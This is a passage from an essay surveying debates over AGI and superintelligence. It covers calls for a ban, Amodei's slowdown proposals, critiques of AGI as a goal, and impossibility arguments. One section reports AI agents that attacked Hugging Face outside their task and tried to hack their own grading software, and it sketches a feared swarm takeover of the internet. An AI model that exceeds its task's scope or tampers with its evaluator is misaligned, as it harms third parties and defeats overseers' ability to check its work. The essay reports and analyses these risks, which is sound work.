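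Castanet's *Prince Harry, Meghan join call for ban on development of AI 'superintelligence'* names among the first signatories Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, along with the Trump ally Steve Bannon and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser. The Center for AI Safety counted five Nobel laureates, and the Future of Life Institute also lists researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. The list is good evidence that opposition crosses political lines and includes researchers at AI laboratories, but weaker evidence about whether anyone can control a superintelligence, since most signatories do not work on that question.

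Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who signed, describes this as a requirement for adequate safety measures rather than a ban in the usual sense. He says the technology's own developers see a significant chance that it will cause human extinction. The requirement would apply earlier than Genewein and colleagues' definition suggests, because the preamble defines superintelligence as a system that significantly outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. A machine that easily beat every individual expert but lost to a large organisation would therefore be prohibited, even though it would not be an ASI by Google DeepMind's standard.

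The first condition is hard to meet because scientists would have to agree about the safety of a machine that nobody had built. The prohibition allows them to study weaker systems in the meantime, but a method that works while people can check a system's answers may not work once they can't. It is unclear how far evidence from weaker systems could show whether the method would still work.

Many opponents think the world can have most of the benefits without superintelligence. The actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt, another signatory, wants "specific AI tools that can help cure diseases", and the Future of Life Institute likewise argues that tools could help solve the most pressing problems. A broader declaration followed in March 2026. The declaration, which appears in Stop the Race to Replace Humans' *Say No To Reckless AI*, repeats the demand for a prohibition and adds that AI systems must not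 be able to replicate themselves, improve themselves autonomously or resist shutdown. The institute's chair, Max Tegmark, complained that companies want to build something that "by definition, can replace every human job", according to Dawn's *Left, right and faithful unite to demand human control over AI*. That objection would apply almost equally to AGI under the definition in OpenAI's Charter. Dawn also reports that critics in Silicon Valley and the White House say the institute's efforts would slow innovation and let China get ahead.

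### Slowing down without stopping

In September 2026 Amodei took a position between these two camps. He wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors, and that this progress could outpace people's ability to control the systems. He was also alarmed that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face, which was unrelated to their task, and tried to hack the software that was grading them. He feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers.

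Amodei proposed three steps, which he called "pacing the frontier". Companies would give outside evaluators the same access as employees, developers in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, and governments would then seek agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed to the first step. Amodei does not want to halt training. He thought a pause made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers, but that an extra year or two of study would now greatly reduce the risk.

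Altman agreed and promised that OpenAI would also admit evaluators. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Elon Musk, who runs xAI, endorsed the proposal but thought research itself was unlikely to slow, and suggested that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. Withholding a release would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, because those agents were still being evaluated.

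Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that Trump rejected a slowdown because "whoever wins AI wins". If a rival state would carry on regardless, slowing down gives up the lead without making anyone safer. Amodei takes this worry seriously and wants to keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China so that it cannot overtake the United States during a slowdown, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. But Alberto also quotes the Chinese newspaper Global Times, which called the proposal an attempt to curb China's AI development. The export controls that might make a slowdown acceptable to the United States therefore also make it harder for China to accept.

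Campaigners wanted more than pacing. Anthony Aguirre, in a *Statement* (2026) for the Future of Life Institute, welcomed calls for pacing at the United Nations but said the urgency required practical solutions. His colleague Mark Brakel, in another *Statement* (2026), asked for pressure on companies to limit recursive self-improvement immediately.

In November, Amodei moved some way towards the signatories of the Statement. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed laws that would include risk assessments, audits and "speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement". He still considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes that developers can build it safely. If Anthropic came to believe otherwise, he writes, it would stop. The signatories would forbid superintelligence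 until scientists broadly agree that it is safe, whereas Amodei would let development continue, under limits, unless its builders conclude that it is unsafe. Anthropic has a commercial interest in that conclusion, which is a good reason to involve outside evaluators in the decision.

### Wasteful goals and harmful goals

A goal can be a waste because the attempt fails, or a mistake because it succeeds. Critics of superintelligence make both charges, often without separating them, although the charges depend on different facts. A simple formula for the expected value of pursuing the goal shows where they differ:

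$$EV = p\,[\,qB - (1-q)H\,] + S - C$$

$p$ is the chance of reaching superintelligence, and $q$ is the chance that people can control it if it is reached. $B$ is the benefit if they can, $H$ is the harm if they cannot, $S$ is the value of any by-products, and $C$ is the cost. Suppose, with invented numbers, that $C = 1$, $B = 20$, $H = 100$ and $S = 0$.

| | Success unlikely ($p = 0.05$) | Success fairly likely ($p = 0.5$) |
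|---|---|---|
| Control very likely ($q = 0.95$) | −0.3 | +6 |
| Control less likely ($q = 0.8$) | −1.2 | −3 |

In the top row, the project is wasteful only if success is unlikely, and a technical breakthrough would make it worthwhile. The same breakthrough would make the outcome worse in the bottom row. Rapid progress is therefore evidence against a critic who expects the money to be wasted, but it should worry a critic who expects that nobody will be able to control the result. Someone who thinks superintelligence is impossible has no reason to fear its arrival, though the attempt to build it could still do damage. The Hugging Face attack involved systems well short of ASI, and enough incidents of that kind would make $S$ negative.

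The formula leaves out who bears the loss. Investors in a failed attempt chose to take that risk, but most of the people an uncontrolled superintelligence might harm have made no such choice. This is a reason to demand public consent as well as scientific agreement, as the Statement does.

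## The case for other goals

Some researchers would drop both AGI and superintelligence as goals even if both were within reach. Some of them object to how pursuing these goals affects research, and others object to the idea of general intelligence itself. They write mostly about AGI, but much of their criticism also applies to superintelligence, because people disagree about what that term means too.

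### Six traps

In *Stop treating ‘AGI’ as the north-star goal of AI research*, a position paper for a 2025 machine-learning conference, Borhane Blili-Hamelin and 15 colleagues describe six "traps" that make it harder to choose good research goals. They argue that talk of AGI makes all six worse.

A shared word can hide disagreement, which critics of AGI as a research goal call the illusion of consensus. News stories, marketing and research papers repeat claims about AGI as if everyone meant the same thing by it. Vague concepts also make bad science worse. For example, researchers have credited a model with "imagination" because it linked objects to a wider visual context, without asking whether human imagination works like that. The critics also object to presuming value-neutrality, which means treating a goal as purely technical when it depends on political or ethical choices. Their example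 is universal intelligence, the idea behind the Legg–Hutter score.

In a goal lottery, luck or incentives decide which goal people adopt. They give the example of OpenAI defining AGI by economically valuable work, which they say reduces scientific and social questions to economic ones. Generality debt means relying on a tool's flexibility to put off deciding what it is for. The name comes from "technical debt", which programmers build up by taking shortcuts. They list eight meanings of "generality" in machine learning and complain that most papers don't specify which one is intended. Normalized exclusion means leaving communities and outside experts out of the choice of goals. They blame it for failures such as recognition software that mistook Black people for gorillas, a fault that persisted for more than eight years after it was discovered.

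These examples show that the traps are real, but not that pursuing AGI makes them worse. The software that mislabelled people was narrow AI, and so are many of the systems whose developers chase top scores on popular benchmarks. The link to AGI is clearer where money is concerned, because current attempts need computing power that even leading universities can't afford. This gives a few large companies a great deal of influence over what the whole field works on.

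Blili-Hamelin and colleagues recommend that researchers state specific goals, pursue many goals by many methods, and give more people a say in choosing them, including users, data annotators and experts from other disciplines. They also recommend spreading computing power more evenly. The history of AI lends some support to this advice, because researchers neglected deep learning, the basis of today's models, for decades while industry invested in expert systems, which follow hand-written rules. Supporting both approaches would have reduced the harm from misjudging which was more promising.

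Blili-Hamelin and colleagues would drop AGI as a goal rather than define it better, for three reasons. First, people usually want AGI as a single unifying vision, which conflicts with having many specific goals. Second, the word has so many associations that interested parties can project a utopia or a catastrophe onto it, however carefully researchers define it. Third, if the field must have one overarching goal, they think it should be to support and benefit human beings. They do admit that Morris and colleagues avoided the illusion of consensus by setting out the disagreements openly, and that somebody might escape the other traps too.

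That last goal is vaguer than AGI, and OpenAI already claims to serve it. But researchers have established ways to find out whether a particular tool helps patients or students, so the goal could at least guide the choice between specific projects.

### Superhuman adaptable intelligence

Goldfeder and colleagues accept a single guiding goal for the field, but they reject AGI as that goal because they think general intelligence doesn't exist, even in people. Evolution fitted humans for survival, so walking feels easy and chess feels hard, although chess is much easier to program. They call Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the best chess player in history, good only by human standards, since a modern computer can easily beat him. LeCun, one of the paper's authors, had already made this argument on a podcast, according to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*.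 He said people lack the memory to search through enough possible moves.

Goldfeder and colleagues argue that a goal must be feasible and internally consistent, and that there must be a clear way to assess progress towards it. They list seven definitions of AGI and find that each fails at least one of these criteria. They consider the definitions of Hendrycks, Hassabis and Chollet inconsistent because these call human abilities general. They consider Morris's levels and the Legg–Hutter score infeasible because no system with finite resources could perform well across so many tasks. They find that OpenAI's definition can't be assessed because the list of tasks to test keeps growing. The seventh entry is OpenAI's wording again, mistakenly credited to Morris and colleagues, and this time Goldfeder and colleagues reject it as inconsistent.

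Four of the seven failures are therefore about the word "general". Anyone who says "human-level AI" instead, as McCarthy and Nilsson did, avoids the charge of inconsistency without changing the goal. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that wording matters when it defines a field's goal, and that taking humans as the model of generality leads people to aim for imitation, which is too low a goal.

Their alternative is superhuman adaptable intelligence, which must be "capable of adapting to exceed humans at any task humans can do". It must also be able to adapt to useful tasks that humans can't do. They would measure progress by how quickly a system learns new skills. They expect progress to come from self-supervised learning, in which a system learns from the structure of unlabelled data, and from world models, which let it simulate the results of an action before taking it. They expect combinations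 of specialised parts to work best, but they don't insist on any one design.

This goal has problems on the same three criteria. Learning to beat people at everything they can do is harder than matching them, so it is no more feasible than AGI defined by human abilities. Many people would also call a system that could adapt so widely "general". Learning speed is hard to assess too, because it has to be measured on some set of tasks, and one system may learn languages quickly and motor skills slowly. Goldfeder and colleagues limit the non-human tasks to those with "utility", but leave others to define it. This leaves the choice of tasks open, which they criticise OpenAI for doing.

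### What the No Free Lunch theorem proves

Goldfeder and colleagues cite the No Free Lunch theorem to show that complete generality is not feasible. They take the theorem to mean that no single algorithm works best for every problem. There are several such theorems. Wolpert's *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020) summarises the results that he and others first published in the 1990s: if every possible problem is equally likely, all algorithms perform equally well.

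Suppose a program has seen three objects, all labelled "yes", and must predict the label of a fourth. Two rules fit what it has seen, one that makes the fourth a "yes" and one that makes it a "no". If these are equally likely, the program has a 50% chance of being right whatever it predicts. More data doesn't help, because for every rule that makes a prediction correct, another rule gives the same labels for everything seen so far but makes the prediction wrong.

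This result also applies to specialised programs. A program that predicts the shapes of proteins would do no better than guessing if every conceivable link between proteins and shapes were equally likely. Wolpert imagines a scientist who tests several methods on held-back data and then adopts the one that did worst. Averaged over all possible problems, this scientist does as well as a colleague who adopts the best. Scientists don't work this way because they assume that real problems have some pattern. Wolpert himself says that the theorems are not a reason to treat all problems as equally likely.

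The theorem doesn't even rule out a high Legg–Hutter score, which gives simple environments more weight than complex ones. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) defends this preference for simplicity and calls the assumption of equal likelihood "misguided" for the real world.

The theorem applies even less to definitions limited to tasks people care about. In *On Classes of Functions for which No Free Lunch Results Hold*, Igel and Toussaint start from a proof that the theorem applies to a restricted set of problems only if the set is "closed under permutation". If each problem is to find the lowest point in a landscape, such a set must include every landscape that can be made by shuffling the heights in any of its landscapes among the locations. Shuffling the heights at random would remove the hills and valleys, so the height of one point would no longer be a guide to the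 height of its neighbour. Igel and Toussaint prove that a negligible fraction of possible sets are closed under permutation, and argue that the sets people meet in practice probably aren't.

A general learner isn't guaranteed to succeed even when the no-free-lunch theorem doesn't apply. *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization* calls such an exception only a "Free Appetizer", and Wolpert warns that knowing some problems are more likely than others doesn't by itself show which algorithm to use. The learner's assumptions still have to suit the problems that actually occur.

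*The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) offers evidence that one set of assumptions suits many real problems. Random data almost never has a short description. The chance that a program can describe a random string in at least 21 fewer bits than the string contains is at most about one in a million. Real data sets compress far better than that. The researchers also turned tables about airline delays and advertising clicks into images and gave them to networks designed for computer vision. The pixels formed no meaningful picture, yet the networks fitted the correct labels better than random labels, and the researchers could prove that much of this performance would carry over to unseen cases. Language models, even untrained ones, also assigned higher probability to simple number sequences.

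Goldblum and colleagues make it plausible that one kind of learner can handle very different real problems, but not that it will match the best specialist at each. A general method can also take assumptions about the problem as input. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2022) point out in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* that many standard algorithms require a model of the problem as well as data, so the same algorithm can serve many specialised uses.

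Goldfeder and colleagues have a more practical argument for specialisation that doesn't need the theorem. Training one system on unrelated tasks can make it worse at each of them, so they doubt that an AI that both predicts protein structures and folds laundry could beat a specialist at either. They seem likely to be right if the two systems have equal resources. But AGI only has to match people, which a system could do even if a specialist beat it at every task. It could also contain specialists, as some models already do by sending each query to a specialised subset of their parameters.

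### General or universal?

Hassabis answered LeCun in December 2025 by accusing him of confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence, and Elon Musk agreed with Hassabis. The Decoder reports that Hassabis accepts the practical lesson of No Free Lunch, that any finite system must specialise to some degree in the problems it learns from. He still calls brains "extremely general" because he says their architecture could in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data, as a Turing machine (an idealised computer with unlimited memory) could.

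Goldfeder and colleagues reply that real people have limited time, memory and attention, so they can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. They are right that the appeal to Turing machines proves little, since an old laptop with unlimited extra memory could also compute anything computable, and nobody would call it generally intelligent. But failing at most of the problems that people can't handle is no great limitation, because those problems, like the shuffled landscapes, have no pattern for anyone to learn.

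Hassabis makes a better point when he says it is amazing that brains that evolved for hunting and gathering could invent chess, science and the Boeing 747. Goldfeder and colleagues say that people adapt well within the range of tasks they evolved to address, but people did not evolve to design aircraft. If that range is wide enough to include aircraft design, matching it is a worthwhile goal, whatever it is called.

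### The wrong goal for now

In *Is AGI the right goal for AI?*, Gary Marcus objects to AGI as a near-term goal. He urges companies to build specialised tools for science, medicine and education instead, because general-purpose language models make too many errors. He still believes AGI could change the world, and he published a definition of it with Hendrycks and colleagues on the same day as this piece.

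Kriuk (2026), in *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence*, gives a longer argument in three steps. AGI would require solutions to several open problems, including learning from little data, retaining old skills while learning new ones, and knowing what one doesn't know. Kriuk first argues that most of these are failures to adapt without human help. Second, adaptivity can be measured now, whereas nobody agrees how to measure AGI. Third, a project that aims directly at AGI must either solve these problems along the way or hope that larger models will make them unnecessary, so it gains nothing by skipping the intermediate goal. Kriuk proposes this index:

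$$\alpha = \left(1 - \frac{h}{h_{\max}}\right)\rho$$

Here $h$ is the average number of settings that a person must choose for each new task, $h_{\max}$ is the number for a hand-tuned specialist system, and $\rho$ is the system's performance as a fraction of the specialist's. If the specialist needs 50 settings, and the adaptive system needs 5 and performs 90% as well, the index is 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.81.

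Kriuk admits that developers could game this index by fixing the settings during training, where the formula wouldn't count them. The index also doesn't measure learning speed, since a system could need no human settings and still take a year to learn a task. The third step is the weakest, because a laboratory can keep AGI as its final goal and adopt adaptivity as a milestone. Kriuk seems to agree, and describes adaptivity as the way to reach AGI.

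### Who benefits from the term

In *The Myth of AGI* (2025), the sociologist Alex Hanna and the linguist Emily Bender argue that people define AGI in whatever way suits their finances or ideology, and that the promise of endless abundance helps technology companies attract investment and public money while avoiding accountability. They say this promise helped motivate both the Stargate data-centre project and a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws that the US House of Representatives had just passed when they wrote. They also cite Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, who dismissed worries about AI's carbon emissions by saying that AGI would solve climate change.

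Schmidt's remark is their clearest example, because it uses a benefit that may never arrive to excuse harm that people already suffer. The other two are harder to judge. Investors might have financed data centres to sell ordinary AI services, and companies have reasons to oppose state regulation whatever they believe about AGI. The promoters' motives are a good reason to ask for evidence from somebody with less to gain, but they don't settle whether AGI is possible or worth having.

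### What a vague goal is good for

Defenders of AGI can reply to all these critics that a goal can organise work without being precise. Chipmakers, power companies, researchers and investors have to make commitments years in advance, and each takes less risk if it expects the others to work in the same direction, even if they don't agree on the exact end point. The Dartmouth proposal was also very broad, and it gave a new field its name and direction.

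Goldfeder and colleagues acknowledge that shared tools and benchmarks create momentum, but think the disadvantages outweigh this benefit. If everyone builds similar language models, they may all get stuck with a design that small changes can't improve, while a better one goes unexplored. Coordination is therefore most useful when people already know roughly how to build something and need each other's parts. When nobody knows which method will work, it helps to have some researchers try different ones.

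Blili-Hamelin and colleagues don't reject unifying goals on principle. They say that strong consensus may be crucial for collective action on the climate crisis, but that AI researchers shouldn't assume they need it. Climate policy also has an advantage that AGI lacks, because governments can state a limit on warming in degrees, and people who disagree on other matters can still check whether the world has exceeded it.

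## The case that human-level AI is impossible

Several philosophers and scientists argue that nobody will ever build AGI, which goes further than rejecting it as a goal. They have to find a fault in Chalmers's two arguments: that the brain is a machine people will be able to emulate, and that engineers can do what evolution did. Some think no computer could do what a brain does. Others grant that a suitable program may exist but say nobody can find it.

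### Gödel's theorem

In 1961 the Oxford philosopher John Lucas argued that Gödel's incompleteness theorem shows that minds are not machines. The physicist Roger Penrose developed the argument in several books from 1989 onwards.

The theorem is about formal systems, which are fixed sets of axioms and rules that a computer could apply mechanically. For any consistent system $F$ that includes basic arithmetic, Gödel showed how to construct a sentence, $G(F)$, that $F$ cannot prove. The sentence amounts to the claim that $F$ does not prove it, so if $F$ is consistent, $G(F)$ is true. The argument against machines then has four steps:

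1. Suppose that a machine could produce everything a mathematician can prove. The machine corresponds to some formal system, $F$.
2. If $F$ is consistent, it cannot prove $G(F)$.
3. The mathematician can see that $G(F)$ is true.
4. The mathematician can therefore do something that the machine can't, which contradicts the first step.

The weak point is step 3. Gödel's reasoning shows that $G(F)$ is true if $F$ is consistent, and a machine can prove that conditional statement too. To conclude that $G(F)$ is true, the mathematician has to know that $F$ is consistent, and $F$ stands for all of the mathematician's reasoning. Nobody knows that people reason consistently. The logician Gottlob Frege spent years building a foundation for arithmetic, and in 1902 Bertrand Russell showed him that it led to a contradiction.

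If human reasoning is inconsistent, Gödel's theorem doesn't limit a machine that matches it. *Incompleteness for stably computable formal systems* (2022) credits Alan Turing with suggesting that the obvious way around the theorem is to give up consistency. *Goedel's Incompleteness Theorem* (2021) makes the related point that mathematicians have to choose their assumptions before they prove anything. That process is fallible, and the theorem gives no reason why a machine couldn't do it as well.

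Penrose offered a more elaborate version in 1994. A mathematician supposes "I am $F$" and adds this supposition to $F$ to get a stronger system, $F'$. The supposition then lets the mathematician deduce that $G(F')$ must be true, although $F'$ can't prove it. *Artificial Intelligence is stupid and causal reasoning won't fix it* (2020) gives Penrose's conclusion, which is roughly that mathematicians do not rely on any procedure they could know to be sound. A believer in AGI can accept that, because mathematicians might use an unsound procedure, or a sound one too complicated for them to recognise as sound. The philosopher Peter Koellner thinks the argument probably has logical problems that nobody can resolve, even if people reason soundly.

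Gödel drew a weaker conclusion, that either the mind surpasses every machine or there are mathematical problems that people can never solve. Lucas and Penrose went further and claimed that the mind is not a machine, as *The Code of Mathematics* (2018) points out. Most philosophers and logicians don't find their arguments fully convincing, according to *Gödel's incompleteness theorem and the Anti-Mechanist Argument* (2019), though they disagree about what is wrong with them. *Provability of Consistency* (2026) adds a new objection, that the standard axioms of arithmetic can be used to verify their own consistency after all, in a sense closer to what the mathematician David Hilbert wanted. This would remove the supposed blind spot, but the older objection doesn't depend on this result.

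Lucas denies that the mind is a machine. Penrose thinks the mind is physical, but conjectures that the brain uses quantum processes that no ordinary computer can carry out. Both claim that human-level AI is unattainable in the mathematical sense, but Penrose's argument applies only to computers, so it might not rule out an artificial device that used the same physics as the brain.

Even if the argument were sound, it would prove little about AGI. It would show that a machine can't recognise the truth of its own Gödel sentence, and most adults have never tried anything similar. A machine that failed only at this could still match the median adult on most cognitive tasks. It could also far exceed people at almost everything else, so the argument doesn't rule out ASI either. Penrose believes the failure reveals a general lack of understanding, but the theorem doesn't support that further claim.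 A machine's success in mathematics wouldn't refute him, because his argument allows a machine to prove any number of ordinary theorems.

### Skill and the body

In *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus attacked symbolic AI, in which programmers write down facts and rules for a computer to apply. Drawing on Martin Heidegger and Maurice Merleau-Ponty, he argued that everyday skills rest on bodily know-how that rules can't capture. For example, an experienced driver changes gear without thinking about the rule a learner may follow.

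Rules also need interpretation. "Keep a safe distance" means something different in fog, in a funeral procession and behind an ambulance. A programmer can add a rule for each case, but somebody still has to judge which case applies, and a rule for making that judgement would need interpreting too. Dreyfus thought people avoid this regress because they have bodies, needs and a familiar world, which make some things stand out as relevant before any reasoning starts.

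He therefore expected symbolic programs to do well in small, well-defined domains and to fail wherever a task required common sense. He was largely right, and these failures contributed to the field's later troubles. He was less reliable about what machines could achieve by other means. Deep Blue beat Kasparov without human intuition, by examining 200 million positions a second.

The objection to rules does not apply to systems that learn, because nobody writes the rules down. *The AI Race* (Sublime, 2024) describes how AlphaGo Zero, a later version of AlphaGo, learned Go without any human games. It played millions of games against itself and found moves that surprised the best players. Its neural network picks out promising moves without following any stated rule, much as Dreyfus said experts do.

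In the 1992 edition of his book, Dreyfus accepted that neural networks avoid the problem with rules, but he argued that they would generalise as people do only if they shared human needs and had something like a human body. AlphaStar, which plays the video game StarCraft II, seems to illustrate the point. It beat top players but at first could play only on maps it had trained on, whereas even weak human players can cope with a new map. Sublime thinks neural networks are a poor basis for AGI partly because of limits like these. Language models have made Dreyfus's later claim harder to defend, because they can discuss and reason about an enormous range of subjects without having a body. But they learned from text written by people with bodies, so they may have acquired some of what he thought they lacked. The objection still applies to physical skill, but many definitions of AGI leave that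 out.

Dreyfus argued against the idea that engineers, by writing knowledge down, could soon do what evolution did. He did not deny that a computer could in principle simulate the physics of a brain, though he doubted that anyone could do it in practice. His argument therefore shows at most that the methods of his day could not produce AGI, and perhaps that no method could without giving the machine a body. Robots have bodies, so the argument does not rule out AGI or ASI.

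### Minds that nobody can model

The philosopher Barry Smith and the AI researcher Jobst Landgrebe make a much broader claim in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (second edition, 2025). Landgrebe and Smith (2026) restate the argument and answer their critics in *Why machines will still not rule the world*. They are strict materialists, so they think the mind is entirely physical.

They start from the fact that computers run algorithms, which implement mathematical models. A computer can therefore reproduce a system's behaviour only if someone can build an adequate model of it. A human being in a natural and social environment is a complex system. Its parts interact and depend on one another, it is never in equilibrium, and its range of possible states keeps changing. Mathematics can describe such systems only partially and for limited purposes. They conclude that no computer will ever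 have human intelligence, which includes holding a conversation and adapting spontaneously to new situations.

The formal part of the argument is about ergodicity. A process is ergodic if the average over one long history equals the average over many separate histories at the same moment. Landgrebe and Smith take a non-ergodic example from the physicist Ole Peters. In each round of a gamble, a player's wealth is multiplied by 1.5 or 0.6, with equal probability. The average over all players grows by 5% a round, because (1.5 + 0.6) / 2 = 1.05. But a player who wins once and loses once has 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9 of the original stake. After 20 rounds, players who started with $100 have an average of about $265, while someone with ten wins and ten losses has about $35.

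Most guarantees in machine learning assume that later data come from the same distribution as the training data. If they don't, a model that makes few errors in training may make many later. Landgrebe and Smith say that human behaviour and its surroundings never meet this condition, so no sample of past behaviour is adequate for training.

Non-ergodicity can't be the whole argument, because the gamble in Landgrebe and Smith's own example isn't ergodic and yet two lines of arithmetic describe it exactly. They say that the example doesn't generalise to real complex systems. If so, those systems must be impossible to model for some other reason, and the argument depends on the less precise claim about complexity. A changing distribution also removes the guarantee that a learner will succeed, but it doesn't prove that the learner will fail. People too have to learn from a past that differs from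 the future.

The best reply is that people can build something without having a model of it. Farmers bred sheepdogs for centuries without knowing any genetics, and brains evolved without any model of how they work. The developers of a neural network likewise specify how to train it, without a theory of everything it will do once trained. Landgrebe and Smith count the trained network itself as a huge implicit model, and say that it will also fail to model a complex system adequately. But an AGI only has to do as well as people do, not reproduce the behaviour of any particular person. Landgrebe and Smith accept that human brains respond adequately to non-ergodic processes without preparation, and brains do this without a complete mathematical model of the world. To rule out AGI, Landgrebe and Smith would have to show that no algorithm could do the same without such a model, which is the point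 in dispute.

Some defenders of AGI argue that a computer could emulate a brain, citing the physicist David Deutsch's principle that a universal computer can perfectly simulate any finite physical system. Landgrebe and Smith reply that this principle is a conjecture, and that simulating the brain would need the equations and starting state of roughly $10^{26}$ interacting particles, which nobody can measure. This is a serious objection to copying a brain particle by particle, though a coarser copy might be enough. They add that even an exact simulation would only reproduce one possible history of the brain, and would not predict an open environment. But a living person has the same limits, so the simulation would still be as intelligent as the person.

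Landgrebe and Smith thus deny that people will ever be able to emulate a brain or match what evolution did. They call AGI mathematically impossible, but they also say that their thesis is compatible with the brain being simulable in principle, and that nobody can obtain the model in practice. That is a claim about what any present or future method can achieve, and it is weaker than a mathematical proof. If true, the claim would also rule out ASI, which would have to cope with the same unpredictable world.

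Unlike Lucas and Penrose, they make a testable prediction. They expect tests with constantly renewed problems to show that machines can't cope with "token sequences that are absent from their training material" (a token is a word or part of a word). Taken literally, this is already false, because almost any long sentence a user types is a new sequence, and models routinely answer such sentences. The medals AI systems have won at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which sets new problems every year, also count against it.

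Landgrebe and Smith could instead mean new kinds of problem, and they have some evidence that familiar tests exaggerate ability. In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting results on SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark. An audit of 138 problems that a strong model often failed had found flaws in 59.4% of them, and some models could reproduce reference solutions from memory. When a replacement, SWE-bench Pro, appeared in 2025, leading models scored about 23%, compared with over 70% for similar models on the older test. Landgrebe and Smith acknowledge that the new tasks were also harder, and that flawed benchmarks don't prove AGI impossible. They also accept that models make measurable progress on tests that resist memorisation, which is awkward for their prediction.

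### The Ingenia theorem

van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, accept that thinking is a form of computation, so they grant much of what Penrose, Landgrebe and Smith deny. They claim to have proved that building a human-like mind by machine learning is intractable, meaning that the time and data required become astronomical as situations approach real-life complexity. They call the result the Ingenia theorem, after Dr. Ingenia, a fictional engineer who works under ideal conditions.

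Dr. Ingenia can draw as many examples as she likes from a distribution, $\mathcal{D}$, that pairs situations with the behaviours people might show in them. From these she has to find a program that fits in her computer's memory and satisfies this condition:

$$h(n) \ge c + \epsilon(n)$$

The situations take up to $n$ bits to describe. The program responds to a randomly drawn situation as a person might with probability $h(n)$, and a behaviour picked at random would do so with probability $c$. If people might do 2 of 10 possible things, $c$ is 20%, and the program has to beat that by a small margin, $\epsilon(n)$. The margin may shrink as situations get more complex, but no faster than one over some fixed power of $n$. Dr. Ingenia needs only a non-negligible chance of success.

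The proof relies on another problem, Perfect-vs-Chance. Someone receives strings of bits, each labelled 0 or 1, and a promise that one of two things is true. Either some short, efficient program predicts every label, or no short program does noticeably better than guessing. The task is to find out which. The computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that this is intractable. van Rooij and colleagues then argue by contradiction:

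1. Suppose that Dr. Ingenia has a fast method for learning human-like behaviour.
2. Give it the strings from Perfect-vs-Chance as "situations" and the labels as "behaviours".
3. Test the resulting program on new strings, repeat the process several times, and keep the best program.
4. If the best program clearly beats guessing, a perfect program exists. If it doesn't, there is almost certainly none.
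5. This would solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly, which Hirahara showed to be impossible, so the fast method can't exist.

The theorem assumes that the examples are free of errors, that a suitable program exists, and that Dr. Ingenia may use any learning method, including ones nobody has invented. These assumptions make her task easier than a real engineer's, so van Rooij and colleagues regard the result as a lower bound on the difficulty engineers face. The theorem also depends on the standard but unproved assumption in computer science that no efficient method, even one that uses random choices, can solve a large family of hard problems.

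They conclude that any AI built in the next few decades will be at best a "decoy", which looks human-like only until someone tests it properly.

### Guerzhoy's reply

In *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, Guerzhoy (2024) finds the mistake in step 2. The letter $\mathcal{D}$ stands for human behaviour when van Rooij and colleagues introduce the problem, but in the proof it stands for any distribution that a computer can sample efficiently. A method that learns human behaviour might still fail on the arbitrary strings of Perfect-vs-Chance, in which case there is no contradiction. The proof shows only that no fast method can learn everything, which computer scientists already knew.

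Human behaviour is far from arbitrary. People who play chess make legal moves, and the photographs they look at contain edges and objects. Treating human behaviour as arbitrary resembles the mistake of using the No Free Lunch theorem against AGI, which applies a result about all possible problems to the much smaller set that people encounter.

Guerzhoy shows that the proof, if valid, would also rule out tasks that programs can learn. Replacing "human behaviour" with the labels in ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, would leave the mathematics unchanged and "prove" that no program can feasibly learn to classify the photographs. Neural networks learned to do this in 2012. The same reasoning would rule out learning to tell whether a picture's average brightness is below 128 on a scale from 0 to 255, which is trivially easy.

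To repair the proof, somebody would need an exact mathematical definition of "human-like". The formula refers to the behaviours a person might show, but van Rooij and colleagues never define these behaviours mathematically. Without a definition, nobody can prove that learning them is hard. The theorem therefore conflicts with Landgrebe and Smith's claim that human behaviour has no adequate mathematical description. If they are right, nobody can repair the proof in this way.

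The proof would also have to deal with inductive bias, a learner's built-in preference for some patterns over others. Networks designed for images learn from photographs much more easily than a blind search would. Nobody knows whether a learner with the right preferences for human behaviour exists.

One possible repair is to argue that some human behaviour must be too hard to learn, because people can follow any algorithm with pen and paper, including ones that encrypt messages. Guerzhoy replies that the learning problem may become much easier if the data include the intermediate steps. If the data leave out something essential, such as a secret key, failure is certain but uninteresting, because a human observer without the key couldn't predict the message either.

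Guerzhoy replied in 2026 in *Computational Brain & Behavior*, the journal that had published the theorem. He argues that the proof by van Rooij and colleagues fails to show that AGI is infeasible, but he doesn't claim to have shown that AGI is possible. They do not seem to have published an answer.

Some of their claims about existing systems can be tested. They write that AI systems fail to meet even the theorem's low standard, which is to be slightly more human-like than chance. That is very hard to believe of a chatbot, since it usually gives sensible replies to questions, which a random string of characters almost never does. They can still say that performance will collapse as situations become more complex. No finite set of tests could refute that, because the theorem is about what happens as $n$ grows without limit. They also treat apparent success as a sign that the tests were too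 easy, which makes it difficult to say what evidence would count against them.

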